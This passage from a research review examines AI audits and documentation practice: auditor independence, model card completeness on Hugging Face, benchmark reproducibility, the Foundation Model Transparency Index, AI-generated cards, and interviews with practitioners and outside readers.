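The best-supported design combines an auditor whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays with re-checks of the auditor's work. Raji and colleagues cited the Gujarat trial as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool of money distributed by the government. But paying from a common pool was only one of the trial's four changes, and the money came from the study. If a government set up a central fund for AI audits but let companies keep choosing their auditors, it would be trying something the trial did not test.

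Research on vehicle inspections also supports the case for independent auditors. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, which supports the auditor mathbabe's objection to auditors who also sell repairs. Proposals for AI audits have often not required this independence. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, for instance, left platforms to choose and pay their own auditors.

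Accreditation may not be enough to offset the conflict of interest when a company chooses its own auditor. Raji and colleagues recommended accreditation for AI auditors, along with training and common standards. They found accreditation in every scheme they surveyed where the audited company chooses a third-party auditor. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they falsely reported compliance.

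An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat arrangement most easily for hiring tools. It could assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on vendors, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the same records. Two competent auditors should get the same ratios, but they might disagree about whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because they would write different questions and judge the answers differently. A bonus for agreement could then lead auditors to copy each other's tests and miss the same failures. The trial avoided this problem because the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, and the law set a limit for each pollutant.

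In one study that Raji and colleagues reviewed, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply a long-established health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. For AI, Raji and colleagues suggested replacing vague questions, such as whether a system is biased, with narrower ones, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. Standards can also become too detailed. Research on accounting suggests that auditors may then tick boxes instead of using their judgement, as Power feared.

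In one respect, AI audits are easier to re-check than pollution audits. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another auditor to test, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But a developer may replace a chatbot more often than the three times a year that auditors visited plants in Gujarat. An auditor who stays with one developer can keep up with these changes more easily, and Duflo and colleagues thought that longer assignments might suit complex businesses. However, an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

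Simple grades are harder to transfer. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the original study of hygiene cards, warned that they might not work for health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care to their members. He thought that members want different things, so one grade would not mean the same to all of them, and that the organisations might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). A single grade for a general-purpose chatbot would have the same problem, because it would have to cover everything from homework to medical advice. A warning about one well-defined use, such as an alert that a hiring tool failed its last bias audit, would be closer to what worked on Yelp.

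The dispute over checklists is most relevant to documentation. A company that reports having model cards for 98% of its models provides the same kind of evidence as Ontario's hospitals did. This evidence does not show whether teams used the cards. No randomised trial has shown that staff commitment explains why some checklist programmes succeeded, but researchers can at least measure that commitment.

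Harm from AI is also harder to count. Hospitals record deaths, but researchers still disagree about whether checklists reduce them. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone that it was unfair. Governments tend to act after a scandal, so reported incidents may fall after a new AI law only because the worst period has passed, as with salmonella in California.

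Raji and colleagues proposed a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, partly to show auditors where to look. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the condition of their streets. If the same is true of AI, a regulator that relied on complaints could overlook some of the people these systems harm most.

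## What published documents contain and leave out

The Ontario study relied on hospitals' own reports of how often they used the surgical checklist. AI documents are easier to check because anyone can read a published model card. Researchers have examined many thousands of these documents, mostly with software that searches for particular sections or facts.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large counts of model cards. It covers Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models, in October 2022. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card were rarely downloaded.

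Hugging Face offers a model card template, but developers decide what to write and often give similar sections different titles. Liang and colleagues therefore used software to search titles and text for keywords. For instance, a card that mentioned CO2 counted as having a section on environmental impact.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
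|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section of a model card mainly helps engineers who want to build on the model. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs the sections on evaluation and limitations, which most model cards lacked. Over time, training sections became more common and limitations sections became rarer. The decline in limitations sections remained after the researchers controlled for the type of model.

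Even completed sections often left out what model cards were designed to report. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results for separate groups of people, but evaluation sections tended to give scores for the whole test set. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Only about half discussed the limits of the training data, and about half those of the model.

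A keyword search can miss a limitation that a developer describes in unusual words or in a linked paper. It can also count a section as complete when the text contains the right keywords but is false.

### Adding cards to popular models

Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on documentation outside a laboratory. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week, then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for changes that affected all models, they tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

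In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models left alone, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could also have produced much of the increase.

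Even a reliable rise in downloads would not be evidence of safer use. If a card warns that a model performs badly on medical records and the warning works, hospitals will download the model less often. A card that attracts more users may also lead to more misuse. Liang and colleagues did not measure what anyone did with a model after downloading it. And because a researcher wrote the cards, the experiment could not show whether writing one makes developers think harder about their work.

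### What guidelines ask for

A model card can follow the Hugging Face template and still omit a great deal. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled a longer list of 43 things a developer should explain or provide, such as a risk assessment or a procedure for contesting harmful behaviour. They drew these requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation formats, including the original model card and IBM's FactSheet. They then recorded whether each guideline, format and card covered each requirement at all.

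Five of the cards were chosen at random from those that earlier studies had praised, and five from those of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements and the trending cards covered 11. All ten cards gave information about the quality of the data, training or results and referred readers to other documents, but only one reported on an audit. None explained how the developers had traded off competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness, or how they would handle a claim from someone the model had harmed.

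Part of this gap comes from the format. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that the original model card format includes 20 of the 43 items and the FactSheet 24, so a developer could complete every section of a model card and still miss more than half the list. Some items also depend on what other people build. For example, the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how an app based on it will tell users they are talking to an AI. The comparison shows what even well-regarded cards leave out, but ten cards are too few to estimate how common each omission is.

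### Reports of test results

Many model cards include scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the test was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects benchmark scores from many sources and shows what is missing. By June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

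The tool assesses reproducibility by checking whether each result comes with a few settings that another tester would need. The basic ones are temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of AI agents require more, including the limits on what the agent could do or spend. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator reported results for the same model and benchmark. In those cases, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

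The check ignores hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even a result with no missing settings may be hard to repeat. The tool may also count a setting as missing when the developer published it in a document that the tool did not collect.

Reuel and colleagues measure completeness separately for each benchmark, as the share of 28 fields that contain information. The fields include what the benchmark is supposed to measure and its known limitations. A partly completed field earns partial credit. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields.

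That figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. The tool had a matching descriptive card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. At least one field, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, was also new and relied on information that no developer had yet volunteered.

The tool can also reveal disagreements between reported scores, which a count of fields cannot. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of these differences. Without the test settings, a reader can't tell whether one of the scores is wrong or the organisations ran different tests.

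### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large AI companies spread their disclosures over system cards, policies, blog posts and other documents, so counting the sections of one card would miss much of what they publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities instead score the companies, and they published the first of three editions, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in 2023. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses.

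The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. The researchers gather information about a company's main model, award a point for each indicator the company satisfies, and let the company respond. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

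For most indicators, a company earns the point by disclosing information, whatever it shows. Publishing a carbon emissions figure, for example, earns the point however high the figure is. A few indicators require action, such as releasing the model's weights or paying people who report flaws. All points count equally, so publishing an organisation chart adds as much to the score as publishing an evaluation of the model's risks.

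| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Public information found by the researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers compiled the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 reflected some real gains, but the group of companies had also changed since 2023. Companies used their reports to publish previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. These new disclosures made up about half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

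The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues concluded that the earlier progress had been reversed, but they had also replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. A company could therefore publish the same information as in 2024 and get a lower score. Scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall came from the changed indicators.

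Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four each lost fewer than 10. IBM and Writer improved. At least some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs published the amount of computation used to train its model, its energy use and its carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had the third-highest score.

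Companies also became less willing to answer. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers were a weak forum in Bovens's sense. They asked questions and published a judgement, and in 2024 many companies responded with new information. But the researchers could not require an answer, and a low score had no consequences beyond publicity.

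Comparisons within one edition are safer, because all the companies faced the same questions. In 2025, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM, whose researchers had proposed FactSheets in 2018, scored 95. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than those that serve mainly consumers or both groups. This is consistent with Arnold and colleagues' expectation that suppliers would document their services to win customers' trust, but only four of the companies sold mainly to businesses.

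Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and how those models affect the economy. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. A year later, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) called on companies to publish the training compute for each of their models.

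Companies tend to publish test results, but no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it memorized the answers, and readers cannot correct for this.

### Cards written by software

Software can fill many of these gaps with little effort if it has access to the information. Of the 639 Hugging Face model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 (85%) appeared to get it from a tool that had built the model and tracked emissions during training. Software could record test settings such as temperature in the same way.

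Language models can also write sections of documentation from information published elsewhere. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, divided a model card into 31 questions. Their system searched a model's research paper and code repository for relevant passages and wrote an answer to each question. Human evaluators gave its best version 7.28 for completeness, against 1.92 for cards written by people. Counting completed fields would therefore suggest a large improvement, but the generated cards were no more accurate, scoring 6.56 against 6.66 for those written by people.

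Newer systems still have trouble when the sources contain little information. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 2,541 examples. On average, the models completed over 70% of the fields on model details and performance, but under 50% of those on ethics and maintenance. Completeness was a poor guide to quality. Two models completed similar shares of the fields in model cards, 73% and 79%, but AI judges rated their cards 3.94 and 4.55 out of 5. The researchers recommended treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

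*AdaQE-CG*, a system by Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), fills remaining gaps in a model's card with information from the cards of similar models. It can borrow limitations, intended uses and ethical considerations, but not facts such as the developer's name. RiskRAG also draws on similar models' cards. Borrowed information can alert a developer to a risk worth testing, but if nobody tests it, a reader may mistake a guess based on another model for a finding about this one.

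Human evaluators preferred cards written by people to those generated by AdaQE-CG, but AI judges scored AdaQE-CG's dataset cards higher than the human-written ones. A platform that used AI judges to grade dataset documentation might therefore reward cards that people find less useful.

Software that generates model cards cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. The code of a hiring tool might show that it ignores career breaks shorter than six months, but not whether the developers chose six months after testing the effect on women or because a customer asked for it. A language model might also invent a plausible reason, which would be worse than a blank if the card later became evidence in court.

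### What a count can show

Counts can show what is missing from published documents. If a card has no limitations section and links to no other document, readers can't learn about the model's limits from it. Counts can also show whether developers publish more after a platform or a law requires it. They can't show why a section is empty. The developer may not have run a test, may have had no time to write about it, or may have preferred to keep the result private.

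A completed section is also weak evidence of accuracy. The hiring tool discussed earlier had an impact ratio of 0.98 on invented CVs but 0.80 for real applicants. A card with every section completed and a reported ratio of 0.98 would score higher than a half-empty card that reported 0.80, but it would be more misleading. Counts of completed sections don't show whether anyone read either card before buying the software.

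The half-empty card in this example is useful, as are many real ones, because a buyer may need only the licence or a sentence saying that the model works only in English. Reuel and colleagues designed their tool so that even a partial record can help a reader compare results, and it doesn't give a pass or fail. For example, the tool can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark to one advanced section of a particular version of the test. A reader who knows that will not take the score as a measure of general mathematical ability.

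This is a good argument against dismissing incomplete cards, but it is weakened because the gaps aren't random. Developers on Hugging Face described training far more often than limitations, and the companies in the index published test results without the information on overlap needed to interpret them. A reader who sees only what developers chose to include may therefore get too favourable an impression. Marking the gaps, as Reuel and colleagues' tool does, at least warns the reader that information is missing.

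## Interviews and workplace studies inside companies

Researchers can count the many model cards that lack a limitations section, but to find out why, they have to talk to the people who write them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover documentation and other responsible AI work, such as testing systems for fairness and explaining their decisions.

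Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They accepted only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence directly from people in industry. Two researchers took notes on every paper, and the team sorted the notes into themes. All nine researchers had written papers that qualified for the review, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but are partly reviewing their own work.

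Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal how a process works. For example, a developer may explain that a model card has no limitations section because the launch was two days away. But 27 interviews can't show how many cards are incomplete for that reason, or how much an extra week would improve them.

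Participants also came mostly from the US and Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of papers with US participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so the exact balance is unclear. Most studies looked at conventional predictive systems. Deng and colleagues doubted that all the findings would apply to generative AI and called for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

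### From improvised to routine documentation

Studies from 2022 and earlier found that companies often had no process for documenting responsible AI work. People who cared about it kept notes and seldom got credit. More recent studies describe documentation as a standard activity that is often part of somebody's job. Some teams now keep an internal database of failures that users report. At some companies, good documentation of model evaluations counts towards staff performance targets, though Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this.

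The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because most of the evidence compares different people at different companies. Recent studies also describe more people with dedicated roles, such as AI ethics specialists. If researchers now interview more of these specialists, documentation will seem more routine even if ordinary product teams work as they did before. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this change in attitudes does not show that their documents improved.

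People may also describe their own work too favourably, especially to a researcher who studies responsible AI. Ontario's hospitals may have done the same when they reported on their use of the surgical checklist. Complaints about an employer are less likely to be biased in this way, though a team that wants more staff has a reason to stress how overworked it is.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. That figure doesn't measure how many companies do this, and researchers who look for obstacles tend to find some. Still, the complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. On documentation, recent studies report that standards differ between teams, that nobody is sure who owns a document, and that writers can't keep up with frequent changes to a model. Some practitioners worry that they are filling in forms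 only to comply with a rule.

### How working conditions change what a document says

In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had recently worked with. They interviewed each practitioner before and after the exercise, and published the study as *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). Two of the researchers later worked on Deng and colleagues' review, which cites the study.

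A datasheet mostly helps people who don't yet know the dataset, so the person who has to write it benefits little. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant told Heger and colleagues. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar views from 24 practitioners at large technology companies, smaller AI firms and consultancies. A startup founder called documentation a "luxury", and some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not affect their appraisals or promotion.

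People who gain little from writing documentation write as little as they can. Most participants in Heger and colleagues' study answered the first part of a question and skipped the follow-up. For example, when asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available and, if so, how, several wrote only "Yes".

Writers also tend to include what they would want to know themselves. Most of these participants wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use the data, and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. When the form asked if there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five participants gave some version of "no", and others mentioned only legal or policy restrictions. A reader who sees "no" can't tell whether the writer looked for dangers and found none, or never looked. Most participants did not connect the questions with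 responsible AI until the interviewer prompted them.

The exercise was not a fair test of datasheets, because participants got a 15-page form about data they already had rather than questions to consider before collecting any. Ten of the 14 also chose datasets that were constantly growing, although the questions were designed for fixed ones. But companies often write their documentation late, so the results may be a reasonable guide to practice. Some participants found the questions thought-provoking, and one began to apply them to other datasets.

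By the time someone writes the documentation, the person who knows the answers may have left. Chang and Custis found this most often at large companies that were documenting older models. In one case, a model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had gone. The writer then has to reconstruct the history from old files and colleagues' memories. Consultants also worked with clients who might not know the answers, or who might tell them not to spend time on documentation.

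It is often unclear who should answer the harder questions in the documentation. Engineers usually write the documents because they know the model best, but a question about how people might misuse it may call for a lawyer, a designer or someone who knows the customers. Participants in Chang and Custis's study found such questions particularly difficult. Those in Heger and colleagues' study typically didn't ask for help when they were stuck.

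Suppose a data scientist at the company selling the hiring tool has two days to write its model card, and the tool's main developer has left. The code contains most of the information for the training section, and the overall accuracy is in a results file. The former developer knew the test data included few women with career breaks, but never wrote this down. The data scientist finds no mention of a problem, assumes the legal team would have raised one, and writes "no known limitations". Everyone has acted honestly, but the card still misleads the employer who buys the tool. Pressures like these could help explain why public model cards describe training much more often than limitations.

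Some companies have tried to change the conditions under which people write documentation. Chang and Custis heard of firms that required it before a launch review, made it a project deliverable, or assigned it like any other task. One engineer said that completing the task was a reward in itself. On another team, business analysts wrote requirements for developers, whose work then went to testers, so a colleague would soon run into problems with a vague document and complain. Other practitioners kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up later, so they had less to remember.

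These ideas are plausible, but Chang and Custis reported them as recommendations from interviewees and did not test them. The people they interviewed already worked on documentation and may value it more than most. A launch requirement can ensure that a document exists, but a reviewer who wants more than one-line answers has to ask questions and be able to delay the launch.

Newer studies mostly find the same obstacles, according to Deng and colleagues. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 described deadlines so tight that they could test for bias only superficially, which left little to document. The main change is in incentives, since writers now have something to gain where documentation counts towards a performance target. But managers can count documents more easily than they can judge them, and a target based on the count would reward the same one-line answers. Practitioners also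 told researchers that their companies invested more when customers asked for transparency or when a regulation was coming, which suggests that outside pressure can affect the people who write the documentation.

### Why documents fall out of date

A document that was accurate at launch can become wrong if the model changes and the document doesn't. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, call this code–document drift. They reviewed 44 studies of machine learning operations, the work of releasing, running and updating models. A developer may retrain a model, replace some of its data or change a setting, all in the code. The model card is usually a separate file, and nothing in the process prompts anyone to update it. After several updates, the card describes a model that customers no longer use, and neither they nor the company's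 auditors can tell from reading it.

Staff know that documents go out of date, which gives them another reason to neglect documentation. Several of Heger and colleagues' participants trusted the code more than any description of it, and one called the code "the source of truth". If readers expect a document to be out of date, they stop using it, and writers then have even less reason to maintain it.

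Nirujan and colleagues' review bases its discussion of outdated documents largely on *Data Cards* and on a study of model cards by Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, so it is not fully independent evidence for this problem. The review's two screeners also often disagreed about which papers to include and settled these disagreements by discussion. However, the review adds evidence about the records people use to write documents. In 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers mainly logged technical information such as training results. They rarely logged fairness measures or results for separate groups, so anyone updating a model card later would have had to run those tests again.

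One proposed remedy is to link the document to the code. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool for JupyterLab, where data scientists write code and notes together in a file called a notebook. DocML shows the standard sections of a model card beside the notebook, explains what belongs in each, and warns the writer about empty sections when they export the card. The card's text is stored in the notebook, so there is only one copy to update. The writer can also link a section to the code it describes and jump between the two.

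Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, randomly assigning half to use it. All participants learned about model cards, then received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places, including the model's settings. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race, while none of the eight without it did. This is encouraging, but as in Boyd's experiment, the groups were too small to rule out chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.20). DocML did not help people find the planted errors. Each person faced three, or 24 per group, and the group with DocML corrected 9 while the group without it corrected 10.

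The way people worked explains part of this result. Six of the eight people without DocML usually corrected the card but not the notes in the notebook, so the two no longer matched. Others wrote text in one place and copied it to the other. DocML largely prevented such mismatches by keeping a single copy, though that copy can still be wrong about the code. The links took people to the right code more quickly, but they still had to read it and notice that the description was false. An hour-long laboratory session also couldn't show whether the tool keeps a card accurate over a year of updates, which was one of its main purposes.

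Other systems in Nirujan and colleagues' review detect changes automatically. They calculate a hash for the dataset, the program and the trained model. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company stores these hashes when it approves a release. If somebody later retrains the model, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and the software can block the new version until the required evidence is in place. For the hiring tool, a company could require a new impact ratio for every version.

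This would catch an outdated number, but software can't easily check whether a written warning is still true, or whether the person who confirmed it read it. A hash also wouldn't change if the model stayed the same while different kinds of people began to apply for jobs. The company has to monitor the applicants to notice that. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the proposed systems were designs or prototypes, and that few studies had followed their long-term use in real products. Developers may also resist them. An analysis of 53,925 open-source projects found that simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools that require a team to reorganise its work.

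### Three organisations that tried to improve

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, tested its recommendations on documentation with three partners. Tanjaya's *Documentation for Better Transparency* describes the pilots at Intuit, a large financial software company; Biologit, a startup whose software helps monitor the safety of medicines; and the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. Chang and Custis helped design the pilots, so the pilots are not an independent check on the pair's interviews.

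The pilot teams held workshops in which they listed the documents they already produced, who wrote each one and when, and who was supposed to read it. They also answered short surveys about nine common difficulties. Respondents in all three organisations frequently chose keeping documents up to date as a difficulty. The teams rated time as a high cost and spending on items such as new software as a low one. Tanjaya pointed out that staff time also costs an organisation money.

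At Biologit, a team member realised that nothing in the company's procedures prompted staff to write or update documents. Staff often wrote them long after a release, or might forget to write them. The team decided that it needed to coordinate who wrote what and to use plainer language in the documents for its users.

Intuit had more staff and more documents, but the documents were scattered and varied in content and quality. To find information, the pilot team had to approach the leaders of individual model and data teams. The company was already working to automate much of its documentation and keep it on one internal platform. Its legal and responsible AI staff wanted to see the documents for all models in one place. The pilot team compared existing records with a detailed model card and found out which information was missing and where to look for it.

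All three organisations learned about their own weaknesses, but Tanjaya reports no measurements of whether the documents later became more accurate, whether staff kept them current, or whether anyone changed a model because of them. The organisations also wanted to improve and had outside help, so a company that documents its models reluctantly might get less from the same workshops.

The United Nations office had the most developed process of the three. Humanitarian teams submit predictive models, for instance to help plan aid, and a moderator guides them through technical and ethical reviews before the office publishes a report. The teams could explain how their models worked but were not always clear about the ethical implications, such as limitations and bias. The reviewers needed to hear more about the circumstances in which aid workers would use a model. The pilot team concluded that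 the teams and reviewers should talk more and start earlier.

This arrangement comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than a form that an engineer completes alone, because someone outside the team reads the answers and responds to them. However, teams submit their models voluntarily, and the reviewers are also volunteers. The office therefore had to persuade teams that the review was worthwhile, and a team that disliked the questions could presumably have declined to take part.

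## How readers outside companies interpret the documents

Reviewers at the United Nations office could question the teams who submitted models, but most outside readers see only the finished document. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked 19 such readers what they thought of documents from large technology companies. Thirteen worked for civil society organisations, and six were legal experts who had worked on AI regulation. All had informed AI policy and investigated how companies' AI systems affect people.

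Each hour-long session had three activities. First, participants imagined a "magic paper" that could answer any question about an AI system, and listed what they would ask it. Next, they chose one of five kinds of document and read a completed example while thinking aloud. The choices were Google's Data Cards and Model Cards, Microsoft's datasheets and Transparency Notes (which explain how an AI service works and where it falls short), and Meta's System Cards. Finally, they considered hypothetical scenarios. In one, a law had forced companies to answer every question on the participant's list, yet a few years later AI was causing as much harm as before. The participant had to explain what had gone wrong.

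The interviews took place between July and October 2023, and 16 of the 19 participants were in the US. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people they contacted objected on moral grounds to research funded by a technology company. The harshest critics may therefore be missing from the study.

### Four barriers

Participants valued the documents, but thought companies used them to promote self-regulation and shape what society expects of AI. Participants themselves wanted to protect people from harm. Kawakami and colleagues grouped the resulting concerns into four barriers.

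The documents seemed to put users and other affected people second. One researcher was glad that companies had begun to address the kind of errors Buolamwini and Gebru found in gender classification, but said that many community groups feared more than inaccuracy: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another participant read Meta's system card for the Instagram feed, which showed only some of the rules for selecting posts. The participant suspected that Meta had picked harmless ones, and wanted the full list to work out which rules might hurt which groups. Participants knew that no single document could suit everyone, and asked for documents about particular uses, written for the people those uses affect.

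Participants also expected companies to publish documents about their more praiseworthy models and keep quiet about the troubling ones. Outsiders could help most with risky models still in development, which companies have the most reason to hide. A company's lawyers may fear that a written warning would later prove the company knew about a harm. Participants wanted a safe way for companies to share unfinished work. They also wanted records of the decisions behind a model, such as who defined the problem, what work earned staff promotions, and how much the company paid the people who labelled the data. One attorney pointed out that there might have been no problem to define, and that the company might have built the system just because it could.

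A third concern was that people rely too much on transparency to bring about change. One researcher called it the least controversial request and the one least likely to make companies do anything right. Disclosing a harm might even make it seem normal. A lawyer who read the Transparency Note for a service that detects sentiment in text thought the service's limitations were so serious that listing them could not justify selling it. Another participant suspected that minimal documentation helped companies release powerful systems faster by satisfying formal requirements. Participants wanted documents that would help outsiders respond to a harm as well as learn about it.

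Participants thought the documents shifted the duty of responsible use to users. One Transparency Note opened by mentioning "the choices system owners can make that influence system performance and behavior". One participant took this to mean that customers were responsible for making smart choices, and would have preferred Microsoft to explain its own choices and their effects. Another found the examples of limitations too polite. The note used the phrase "that was awesome", which can be sincere or sarcastic. The participant suggested using a crude insult that friends use as a compliment. Such an example would show users how easily the system misreads ordinary speech.

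This last objection is only partly fair, because customers also make important choices. For example, a shop that uses face recognition may decide how close a match must be before a guard stops someone. But a warning protects people much less well than a safeguard the developer could have built in.

Kawakami and colleagues offered a historical explanation for the conflict. In older industries such as pharmaceuticals, such documents generally followed regulation and were used to show compliance. In AI, the documents mostly came before regulation, so the companies that wrote them had a large part in deciding what a good document looks like.

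These are the beliefs of a small group of readers who could not see companies' motives. Some of their complaints are consistent with other evidence, such as the scarcity of limitations sections on Hugging Face. The complaint about showcasing may be less true than it was in 2023, since system cards such as Anthropic's for Opus 5.5 include unflattering results. But companies generally publish these cards with the model, too late for the early collaboration that participants wanted. Kawakami and colleagues warned against using the criticisms as a reason to publish fewer documents.

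### What different groups need

Smith and colleagues, who found that few users knew of system cards, also asked their 400 survey respondents what they needed from generative AI. Users, builders and policymakers all cared most about accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

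Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information and reported whether an AI tool they used provided each one. Smith and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the information was available. The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and under 20 for builders. The three groups gave similar importance ratings, so the gaps differed mainly because of what each group thought was available. The largest gap for users, 55 points, was for an indication of how confident the AI was in its answer.

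Subtracting a percentage of people from a rating gives a number that has no clear meaning on its own, though it allows rough comparisons between groups. Some of the information that seems missing may exist where users don't look. In that case, companies need to make it easier to find and understand rather than publish more.

People's needs also changed with the task. Limits on what the system should be used for were among the three most useful features for 12% of users when they imagined asking a low-stakes question, and for 44% when they imagined asking about their health. Builders became more interested in matters such as training data and independent audits when they had to choose between models. The survey is less informative about regulators, because its scenario for policymakers involved judging a chatbot's answer rather than deciding whether a company had broken a rule.

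Neither study specifically recruited people who had been harmed by an AI system. Campaigners spoke for them in the interviews. Smith and colleagues surveyed people who had chosen to use generative AI, whereas a job applicant rejected by software may never have chosen to use that software.

### One statement and four readers

Suppose the hiring tool's model card states that the tool is "intended to help recruiters rank applications, and not to reject anyone without human review". This is better than many real statements because it also names an inappropriate use. Almost all the cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined gave intended uses, but fewer listed inappropriate ones.

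A developer who connects the tool to an employer's recruitment system can act on the statement by sending low-ranked applications to a recruiter instead of rejecting them automatically. The developer still has to decide what counts as review, since a recruiter who approves 300 rejections in an hour has hardly read the applications. The developer could also ignore the card. *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that model cards and system cards describe a system but do not set binding rules for its use, and proposes adding rules that software can read. The hiring tool might then block a rejection until a recruiter had recorded a decision.

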